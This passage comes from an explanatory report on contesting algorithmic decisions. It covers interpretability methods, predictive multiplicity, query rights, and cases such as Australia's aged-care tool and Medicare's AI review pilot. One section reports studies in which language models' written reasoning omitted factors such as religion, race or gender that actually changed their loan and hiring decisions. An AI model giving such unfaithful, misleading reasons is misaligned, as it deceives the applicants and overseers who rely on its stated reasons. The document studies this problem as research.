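Updates to a model can also change how a category affects its decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 language models on 177 occupations. Models that had been through alignment, the later stage of training that teaches them to follow instructions and social norms, chose female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Comparing the same models before and after alignment showed that it had amplified all three effects. In one model, by the final layer, it had shifted the representation of disability toward rejection and those of race and gender toward hiring. An organization that installs a new version therefore has to repeat its tests, even if the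 instructions and forms stay the same.

### Concept bottleneck models

A bank can use a probe to look for a category in a finished model, or it can build a model that must base its decisions on named categories. In a concept bottleneck model, one part turns a customer's records into values for a fixed list of concepts, and a second part calculates the decision from those values alone.

If Ines's bank used one, the list might include "steady income", "recent missed payment" and "heavy existing debt". The bank could tell her that it had marked "heavy existing debt" as "yes". If she showed that she had paid off the loan, an officer would change the entry to "no", and the second part of the model would recalculate her result. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports experiments with this kind of correction on pictures of birds and animals. The models' accuracy rose steadily as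 the researchers replaced more of the predicted concepts with the true ones.

But information can leak past the names. Many of these models store a concept as a decimal, such as 0.71 for "heavy existing debt". During training the network may start using 0.71 for indebted people in one district and 0.74 for indebted people in another. The second part of the model can then treat the districts differently, although "district" is not on the list. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage makes these models harder both to interpret and to correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it this way:

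leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts (or 0, if that is negative)

If the listed concepts can predict repayment with at most 81% accuracy but the model reaches 84%, the extra 3 percentage points come from information not on the list. When an officer replaces the decimal for Ines's debt with "no", she also removes any other information it contained, so a truthful correction can make the model less accurate.

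Designers can close most of this gap by allowing only "yes" or "no". In the bird and animal tests, these stricter models started out far less accurate than the others and improved slowly when researchers corrected only a few concepts, as an applicant disputing one entry would.

The bank also has to choose the concepts and label thousands of examples before training. The validity tests described earlier are still needed to judge whether "steady income" is a fair measure of anything. Still, a claimant can use ordinary documents to dispute a listed concept without knowing how the network arrived at its "yes".

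### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and bottlenecks work only for categories that someone has already thought of. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find the others. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each representation from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature of the autoencoder (a different sense from a model's input features). Each z is the strength of that direction in this case, and nearly all the z values are zero. A typical autoencoder might have 16,384 directions and use 64 of them for any one piece of text. A person or another language model then reads the examples that activate a direction most strongly and writes a label for it. A bank might hope for labels like "rent leaves late in the month".

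The directions depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers and found that just 30% of the directions in one large autoencoder were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more consistency in a smaller autoencoder trained on an older language model. Across 96 copies, a direction from one copy reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The directions that kept reappearing accounted for most of the reconstruction of the representation, while the unstable ones mostly responded to details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

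As a precaution, a bank could train several autoencoders and cite only directions that recur in nearly all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from such directions and found no apparent loss in reconstruction quality.

A direction that recurs may still have the wrong label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at or near random values. The altered versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They also did about as well at detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and at making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). A readable label with a good score is therefore poor evidence of a category the model uses. In a test on artificial data with known directions, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7%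 to 9% of those directions.

Plain probes do better than sparse autoencoders when the category already has a name. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on the directions from sparse autoencoders with probes trained directly on the representation, using 113 datasets that each required a yes-or-no judgment about a text. On average, ordinary logistic regression on the representation performed better, including when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task.

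Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders on their mortgage model and found no direction for race, although a race direction they had identified separately could reverse the model's decisions. An auditor who had relied on the autoencoders might have reported that the model held no category for race.

### The model's own written reasons

Many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they answer. An agency could send this text to the applicant, who would understand it and could check any fact it mentioned. But the text is useful for a challenge only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

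*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions. The written reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. A model fails the last condition if it produces a refusal directly from the application and then generates a plausible argument for it.

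Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that changed language models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning. They tested seven models on three tasks, including deciding 2,500 invented loan applications. A separate language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it significantly changed the decisions but the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

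One such factor was religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other. The refused applicant would have received a reason that was specific and checkable but misleading, and could have spent months paying off debt because of it.

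Other factors were not explicitly about a protected group, although English ability can be a proxy for national origin, which US credit law protects. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants whose files suggested good English 4.8 percentage points more often, and those who wrote formally 4.4 percentage points more often. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model and detected 85% of them, so the method probably misses some real ones. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics much more often than the other models did, sometimes only to call them irrelevant.

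Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its hiring decision when the signals of race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Tests on general knowledge questions give similar results. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the output of a model that follows the hint acknowledges doing so. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that models trained to reason at length do better on this test than others. However, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that had followed a misleading hint, from 12 models that produce both private reasoning and a visible reply. The two texts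 diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% by model. An agency that discloses only the reply may therefore leave out the more informative text.

Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may explain their decisions more accurately. An agency can test this by changing one fact in a sample of its own cases and checking whether the written reasons change when the decisions do.

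#### Pasquale and Malgieri on generated justifications

The problem is more serious if one system makes the decision and another writes the reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine an agency that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score isn't based on reasons a person could follow. The agency might then use a language model trained on past rulings to write an opinion that supports the result.

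They argue that the agency should not do this, because the opinion would imitate the reasons that people gave in similar cases. A claimant who refuted it would have refuted something that played no part in the decision. They also point out that a judge who tries to justify a hasty conclusion in writing sometimes discovers that the statute doesn't support it, and software that produces a fluent defense on request removes that check.

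Their case rests partly on the claim that a system that predicts the next word cannot understand a legal dispute. That claim has become harder to defend as language models have improved, but the argument does not depend on it, because even an excellent lawyer could not truthfully report the grounds of a decision that someone else made for reasons she never saw.

Pasquale and Malgieri make an exception for approvals, since nobody needs to contest a benefit they have been granted. Of about 1.04 million people who applied for disability benefits in one year, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually were, so more than 200,000 people had to wait for benefits they were due. A score could identify many such claims early. Under their proposal, the agency would audit the system, publish a general account of how it works and keep human review for everyone else. It would never use the score to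 deny a plausible claim. But speeding up some claims can make others wait longer, as with visa applications.

### Choosing a method for a notice

The table applies the four tests to each method and to a readable model, such as a scorecard.

| Method | Is the category stable? | Did it cause the result? | Can a layperson understand it? | Can evidence refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or concept direction | Sometimes; race directions carried over well in one study and badly in another | Only if removing it changes this person's result | Yes, if the label is right | Yes, for a factual category such as irregular pay |
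| Concept bottleneck | The list is fixed, but retraining may change who gets a "yes" | Yes, apart from leakage | Yes | Yes, and staff can correct the entry and recalculate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Often not, unless the bank keeps only recurring directions | Unknown without a separate test | Only through a label that may be wrong | Rarely, until someone confirms the label |
| Written reasons | They may change with the wording of the prompt | Often not | Yes | Yes, but the refusal may stand because it had another cause |
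| Readable model | Yes, until someone changes the formula | Yes, by direct calculation | Usually | Yes |

A bank that keeps its neural network can combine some of these methods. It might use a probe to find that irregular pay counted against Daniel, rerun his application through the whole network with that category removed, and repeat the test on several retrained copies of the model. If the refusal becomes an approval each time, the bank has a reason worth giving him. It should also explain the category in terms of his records: "We treated your pay as irregular because we found no wages in March, July or August. Otherwise we would have approved you." Daniel could then contest that finding with his bank statements for those three months.

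If no category passes, the bank cannot explain the refusal. It should decide the application another way instead of sending the most plausible label on the list.

### Using a readable model instead

The other option is a model whose calculation people can follow from the start, such as a points scorecard or a short set of rules. The usual objection is that such a model would be less accurate.

Nubank's results give some idea of how much accuracy a bank would lose without the learned representation. Adding the transaction network to 291 conventional features raised AUC by a relative 1.25%, which would take an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. At that level, the new model would correctly order about ten more of every 1,000 pairs of customers in which one defaulted and the other repaid. Braithwaite and colleagues consider this a large gain, about three times that of a typical successful upgrade, so the bank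 has a real reason to want it.

The conventional, named features still contributed more to predictive performance than the transaction network. In a smaller experiment, removing the network lowered AUC by 0.96%, while removing the named features lowered it by 2.83%.

These figures do not show how much performance a lender would lose by using a scorecard, because Nubank's earlier model was a set of gradient-boosted trees, which nobody could add up by hand either. A scorecard with a dozen inputs might lose considerably more than 1.25%, or hardly anything, as with the two-input formula that nearly matched COMPAS. The loss varies by task, and a lender can measure it by training both kinds of model on the same data.

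A fair comparison would also count the mistakes that people get corrected. Suppose a scorecard wrongly refuses 60 more people a year than the neural network, but its clear reasons allow 100 more people to find an error and get the refusal reversed. The scorecard would then leave fewer people wrongly refused. AUC does not measure this, because researchers calculate it from the data on file, including its errors, before anyone can object.

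A lender can sometimes keep part of the network's advantage in a readable scorecard. If probes show that the network responds to irregular pay, analysts can add "months without wages in the past year" to the scorecard and measure how much this narrows the gap between the scorecard and the network. This also makes the category visible, so the lender has to defend it.

An agency with long case files could similarly use a language model to extract facts, such as "walks 300 feet with a walker", with the date and page number of each, and then apply a written rule to that list to make the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that a language model's biases can carry over into a combined system, and the model might consistently overlook certain kinds of evidence. But the claimant would receive the list and could point to a wrong entry or a page the model had missed.

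## Giving the person evidence to test the decision

A claimant who knows which facts a model used against her still has to show that the decision is wrong. An explanation of the model rarely proves this, because at most it reveals an error in cases similar to hers. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore ask what evidence should lead an organization, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They identify three kinds: a wrong value in the file, disagreement among equally good models, and a relevant fact that the model never received.

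### A wrong value in the file

Tomas's lender refused him because he scored 609, 31 points below its cutoff. It had recorded his card utilization as 70%, based on a balance of $3,150 and a reported limit of $4,500. His real limit is $9,000, but the latest statement he can find is from before his last increase and shows $7,000. With a $7,000 limit, his utilization is 45% and his score is 646.5, which is enough for approval. He only has to show that his utilization is below about 49%, not prove the exact figure.

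Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a loan refusal based on incorrect data is contestable if the model is right about the corrected file. This is a strong assumption, since no model is right about everyone. But the lender would find it hard to dispute, because it would have to argue that nobody should trust its model even when the data are accurate. For the same reason, a wrong value in the file is usually the best evidence a refused applicant can have.

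Tomas needs to know what the file contains and whether a correction would change the result. If the only error he found was that one of his three inquiries belonged to another man with the same name, correcting it would add 8 points and he would still be refused. Knowing that, he could keep looking for other errors instead of spending two months on a dispute that could not get him the loan.

### Disagreement among equally good models

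Some of the choices engineers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from. If they trained it again with different choices, they might get a model that was just as accurate overall but gave some applicants a different answer. This is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose that Mara, another invented applicant, has no errors in her file. Her bank trains 100 models by the same process, and all of them perform about equally well. Of these, 62 refuse her and 38 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

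chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 0.38

A model is "wrong" here if its decision differs from the one the bank's threshold would require given Mara's true probability of repaying. Nobody knows whether she should be approved, which would make 62 of the models wrong, or refused, which would make 38 wrong, but at least 38 are wrong either way.

The 38% bound describes drawing a model at random, before anyone knows what it will decide. Once the bank has refused Mara, the split among the models does not by itself give the probability that the refusal was a mistake. The bound can also make a strong complaint look weak. If 90 of the 100 models approved Mara and the bank happened to be using one of the other ten, the bound would be only 10%. Telling her the actual split would be more useful.

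The proof assumes that the inputs are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. The bank may well reject the second assumption, since it might have chosen that model for treating groups more equally or for being easier to explain. It could also point out that any threshold leaves some people close to it, and that most of its models refused Mara.

These are good reasons to refuse automatic approval, but not to refuse a review. If a different set of random numbers could have produced an approval, the score is weak evidence about Mara in particular, and an officer should look at the rest of her file. If all 100 scores are close to the threshold, she is a borderline case. If they are widely scattered, the models place her with different kinds of borrowers, and the bank probably needs more information about people like her.

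Predictive multiplicity is useful for learned representations because it requires only the final decisions, so nobody has to name what an embedding contains. The main obstacle is the cost of training a large transaction network 100 times, and each version would also have to meet the bank's standards for fairness and accountability. The bank could retrain only the small network that turns the embedding into a score, but all the copies would then share one embedding, which would probably hide some of the disagreement between them. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to draw the models at random, without using the applicant's data, so that it cannot pick models that support its decision.

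### A fact the model never received

Suppose a model gives Ines a lower score because her pay is irregular. She teaches on term contracts, which her college has renewed every year for eight years. Her file is correct, and the model may be right about most people with this pattern of pay, but it has no input for the renewals. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if considering it would reverse the decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces her earlier drafts and the document's version history.

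They base this on the principle that a decision should use all the available evidence, which they support with a theorem that using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the estimated probabilities are exact. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for other thresholds, including the 0.80 that Ines's bank uses.

Suppose a bank approves 200 people who each have an 85% chance of repaying. About 30 will default, so 30 decisions are wrong. The bank then learns a fact that divides the group into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance, and it refuses the second hundred. Only 5 of the people it approves will default, but it refuses 75 who would have repaid, which makes 80 wrong decisions.

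The new fact still helps the bank. A threshold of 0.80 implies that a default is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, and on that basis the weighted total of errors falls from 120 to 95. But the applicants as a group are worse off. This is a reason to let people add facts when they challenge a refusal, and to be more careful about collecting extra facts on everyone.

An applicant who challenges a decision chooses what to submit, so the bank will mostly see facts that favor her, and it can reasonably ask for documents. The bank also has no formula for weighing a letter from a college, so Ines has to explain why eight renewals make her likely to repay, and the two sides then negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues think an organization should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. A split like Mara's would therefore be a good reason for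 an officer to read such a letter carefully.

### Letting people query the model

Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend what-if access, a right to run the model on altered inputs and see the result. Tomas could enter 45% utilization, get a result of 646.5, and know that his old card statement is worth sending.

Huang and Grote propose a similar scheme in which the person chooses a limited number of queries. Choosing them herself protects her from an organization that would otherwise select the explanation most convenient for itself. Under this scheme, Kyle Behm could have tested whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have.

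People who can query a model may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows everything about his own life but can't tell which part matters to the doctor. They suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. A person with few queries could start with her strongest suspicion or try several unrelated ones. She should also get a copy of the record, so that she doesn't use up queries looking for a wrong value in it.

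Stewart gives a more detailed design, called counterfactual interrogation. After a harmful decision, a person has 30 days to ask for access and can make up to 50 queries. The system returns a score, a confidence interval and a percentile, but does not reveal how the model works. The organization must use the version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the presumption favors the person.

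In Stewart's invented example, Maria is 58 and a hiring model scores her at 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. She can appeal if a change moves her score across the threshold or causes a shift of more than 15 percentile points. The employer must then justify the difference, and if it cannot, Maria gets relief.

Her other tests are less convincing. Replacing the names of older programming tools on her résumé with newer ones raises her score to 0.69, but an employer could fairly answer that these are different skills. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should not affect a score, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

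#### Gaming, copying and privacy

A loan applicant might use the queries to learn how to get approved without becoming more likely to repay. Stewart replies that civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. The comparison is limited because those testers are looking for discrimination, while an applicant wants the money. Huang and Grote add that people who already have advantages are better able to exploit what they learn. For fraud detection, where gaming could defeat the purpose of the system, Stewart would allow queries only through licensed representatives.

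Competitors might also use the answers to copy a model. Stewart argues that 50 queries reveal very little about a model with many inputs, which is plausible for a neural network. But Tomas could reconstruct his lender's whole scorecard from his own result and four queries, one for each input. Revealing such a simple formula may be tolerable, since SCHUFA already shows customers their points for each criterion.

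Privacy is harder to protect. Huang and Grote warn that someone may be able to infer sensitive information from a model's answers, and that the technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited. But a stricter limit makes the person contesting the decision less likely to find the evidence she needs.

The organization could cheat as well, by recognizing test queries and answering them with a fairer model. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests and recommends unannounced tests by regulators, along with logs that show whether the system handles test queries differently.

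#### Documents and transaction histories

Changing a bank history is much harder than changing one number in a scorecard. Daniel, the musician whose bank missed some of his wages, would have to add a year of payments from his orchestra, with dates, amounts and descriptions. He would also have to remove any transfers from his other account that the bank had already counted as income. A network like Nubank's uses the words in each description as input, so his result might depend on how he labeled the wages. If he got something wrong, he could produce a history unlike any real customer's, and the score would mean little.

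The bank could avoid most of this by letting Daniel connect the other account and importing the payments in its usual format. It could offer other ready-made changes, such as removing a loan that belongs to someone else. He would not need to understand the embedding, because the bank would rerun the whole network and show him the new decision.

For a written claim, the claimant could change a phrase without changing its meaning. Stewart's example is a system that treats "anxiety" differently from "anxiety symptoms". If swapping one for the other reversed a decision, that would be good evidence that the system responds to wording, even if nobody could name the category behind it. But a language model may give different answers to the same document, so the agency should run each version several times. If the result stays the same, the claimant has learned only that this phrase did not decide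 her case. Both proposals are untested designs, so nobody knows how many people would find a real error this way.

European law may already support some of this access. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to give one's view under Article 22 of the GDPR should include submitting new facts, and that an explanation can include what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity, where similarly accurate models reach different decisions about the same person. The Court of Justice has suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed a result, which fits this reading. But the company would choose which changes to explain, and the court has not required companies to train multiple models to check for predictive multiplicity.

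### Stewart's study of 168 cases

Stewart tested whether evidence matters in practice by collecting 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, most of them American. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 with at least partial access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 without it. In that one case, California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry. Among the cases with access, the quality of the organization's explanation made almost no difference to the success rate.

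The contrast does not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and plaintiffs may drop a case once the evidence shows nothing wrong. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart acknowledges all this and calls the findings diagnostic.

A further problem is that one researcher coded every case. Recoding 50 of them two weeks later produced the same access rating in 47, which shows that the researcher was consistent but not that others would agree with the ratings. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general. This rule made weak cases more likely to count as cases without access. The paper's figures also conflict. Another table has 13 resolved cases without access, and the text describes three losses as cases with access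 although the case list records them as having none.

The study counts settlements of $50,000 or more and findings by regulators as successes, and its list includes cases about hidden delivery fees and false advertising of AI products. A "success" therefore doesn't usually mean that someone got a wrong decision reversed. The study is good evidence that litigants who win usually have some evidence about the system, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if every refused borrower could query a model.

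Access was also not always enough. Six of the losses were cases against online platforms, including Google and Facebook. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what users post. Lack of evidence is only one of Stewart's five points of failure, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Where the challenge fails | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
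| Opacity | A refusal gives no reason | An explanation |
| Reasons without evidence | A lender cites a short credit history that the applicant cannot check | Access to the evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and past decisions |
| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the record | A duty to correct it |

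Stewart found that lack of evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases. The cases were all disputes that reached a court or regulator, so they are unlikely to include people who never learned why they were refused.

### When the organization claims secrecy

Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula that compared their students' test results with predictions, and could end a teacher's employment over low ratings. The software company SAS treated the calculations as a trade secret. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

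The district also had trouble correcting mistakes. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so fixing one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score. A learned category can have the same problem if the error is in the training data. The judge thought that if the secret formula was incompatible with due process, the district should stop using it for such decisions, but the company did not have to disclose it. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

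A year earlier, in State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted more secrecy. A judge had considered Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing him. Loomis objected that the tool's owner would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The court thought it was enough that he could check his answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights. Stewart attributes Loomis's loss to a lack of evidence, since he could not verify the score or compare himself with similar defendants.

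Under the Loomis approach, a person can find errors in their data but cannot test what the model infers from it. The Houston ruling is a better guide for learned categories, which can be wrong about someone whose records are all accurate. Loomis also gives little support to an agency that follows its score closely, because the court relied on the fact that the score was only one of several considerations.

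Idaho's Medicaid case shows that secrecy can delay a challenge for years even after claimants win. In 2023, seven years after the ruling on the assessment booklet, the court was still dealing with a dispute over a proprietary assessment manual. Such a manual tells assessors how to turn what they see into points, so a participant who knows she scored a 2 for dressing, but not what a 2 means, cannot show that she should have scored a 3.

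#### Medicare's AI review program

Secrecy can also prevent the public from learning whether a system works. On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies use AI to help review the requests. In January, EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, requested records of any tests of the technology's accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations, and in March it sued. Little was known about the data used to train the AI, according to the suit, Healthcare Dive reports.

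The lawsuit produced several batches of records. According to EFF, one shows that Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor, planned to approve every request automatically until its system was ready. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of more than 800 additional pages on October 27.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters in those pages in which the Medicare agency confronted four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no decision letters at all. The agency told the Washington contractor that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and it questioned the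 contractor's pattern of denials.

The New Jersey and Arizona contractors mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. The letters Hanson describes also do not explain how any of the models evaluates a request. But a patient who receives a blank letter has no value to correct and no stated reason to respond to, so even a perfect right to query the model would come too late.

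As safeguards, the program requires a clinician to review every denial, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Contractors otherwise earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they have little financial reason to make appeals easier. They alone should not decide what evidence a patient receives. It took a lawsuit to get these records, and no patient can get the file about her own request from them.

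### Who should see what

An organization can disclose evidence without publishing its model by giving different material to the person, to an expert bound by a protective order (a court order that limits who may see or use confidential material), and to a regulator.

| Recipient | What to disclose | What it could prove | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The values used and their sources, the result, the threshold and a limited number of queries | A wrong value or an overlooked fact | Other people's cases and the details of the model |
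| An expert under a protective order | The model, its training records and comparable cases | A faulty calculation, or a learned category that changed the result | Money to pay the expert, and freedom to tell the client everything |
| A regulator | Everyone's results and access to the live system | Bias, a poor target label or cheating on test queries | Knowledge of the person's circumstances and, often, power to reverse her decision |

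Showing the person her own data is the least burdensome form of disclosure and should come first. A company's claim to secrecy is weakest here, since a competitor would gain nothing by learning that her file lists a paid-off loan. If the decision was made with a scorecard, seeing her data may be enough for her to win the case.

If the model uses an embedding, she will probably also need an expert, who could retrain the model, test whether a category caused the refusal and compare her with similar applicants. Courts can order such access during a lawsuit, as one did in the litigation over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving the hospital. But few people can afford a lawsuit over a car loan, so a public body or a legal aid group would have to provide the expert.

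A protective order can also keep clients from getting the information they need. If Daniel's expert discovers that irregular pay caused the refusal but isn't allowed to tell him, Daniel won't know to mention the orchestra. The order should let the expert tell the client anything the model inferred about them, while protecting the code and other people's data.

A regulator is better placed to find a fault that affects thousands of people, and can compel a company to cooperate without waiting for a complaint. But its findings may come years after the refusal. Tomas and Daniel would get nothing from those findings unless the regulator could order the company to reopen old cases.

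## Running a review that can change the result

Evidence helps a refused applicant only if someone who can change the decision looks at it. Some reviewers see little beyond the score they are supposed to check. Others can see that a decision is wrong but have no legal power to replace it, as in Australia's home-care program, where the government deliberately took that power away.

### Australia's aged-care tool

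On November 1, 2025, Australia introduced Support at Home, a program that pays for care in older people's homes. An assessor visits or phones, asks about the person's health and daily life, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. For people who qualify for ongoing support, an algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, according to HelloCare (2025).

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the Integrated Assessment Tool's result, but by November they had to accept it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that assessors could override the tool only to recommend short-term programs or residential care, not to change someone's level of ongoing home support.

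Part of the algorithm is learned, although the department says that it follows rules and is not AI. The algorithm uses what a person can do, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their care. The published Rules spell out the first two parts but omit the regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data, that make up the third. A learned category could therefore affect someone's funding without appearing in the law that sets that funding.

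At a Senate hearing, an independent senator asked what purpose the official responsible for the decision served. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes a department official as answering that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Assessors' free-text notes help them write a support plan but do not affect the funding level, so if a woman's main difficulty fits none of the tool's questions, describing it in the notes will not change her funding.

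The government limited discretion because, according to officials, people with similar needs had been getting very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20% to 25% of packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. A binding formula removes that variation, but it also repeats any error for everyone in the same situation.

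Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, while the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023. Those trials tested the questions, using earlier versions of the tool. Consultants who reviewed the trial data said it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. They did not examine whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision maker.

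#### Reviews and proposed changes

A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. At the time of the hearing, the department had finished 181 of about 800 reviews and changed 24 decisions. By early June 2026, Liao reports, it had received 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. It had finished 606. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, people withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures don't account for the other 65.

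Reviews can therefore change results, but probably only in some cases. The law requires every classification to follow the Rules, so a reviewer who finds that the answers are accurate but the level is wrong seems to have no more power to change the level than the assessor had. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department has since let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments, which critics call a workaround. That helps when an answer is wrong, but it could also tempt an assessor to alter a correct answer until the algorithm gives the level she wants, which would leave a false record.

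On July 2, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The government, which has a majority in the lower house, moved to shut down debate there. It argued that such broad discretion would undermine fairness and slow people's access to care (Aged Care Insite, *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*, 2026). Its alternative is to let assessment organizations refer difficult cases to the head of the department. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) calls the concerns about the missing override well-founded and recommends giving clinical assessors the power by December 31.

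In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department merely noted this. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so the findings do not show how often the tool is wrong.

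A Senate committee made a similar call in November. In *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, Yesil (2026) supports the override but points out that it would not fix the scoring. In early December, assessors still could not change a level, and the government expected to open its route for exceptional cases in January 2027.

### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Restoring the override would help only if assessors noticed the errors, and experiments suggest that even experts often don't. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

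The cause may be deference to advice in general rather than to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person's group. The third experiment, which tested only civil servants, did not find this pattern, perhaps because a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had just made them more alert to bias.

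A score can also change how much weight reviewers give to risk. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An officer reviewing Ines's refusal might likewise estimate her risk well and still give it too much weight.

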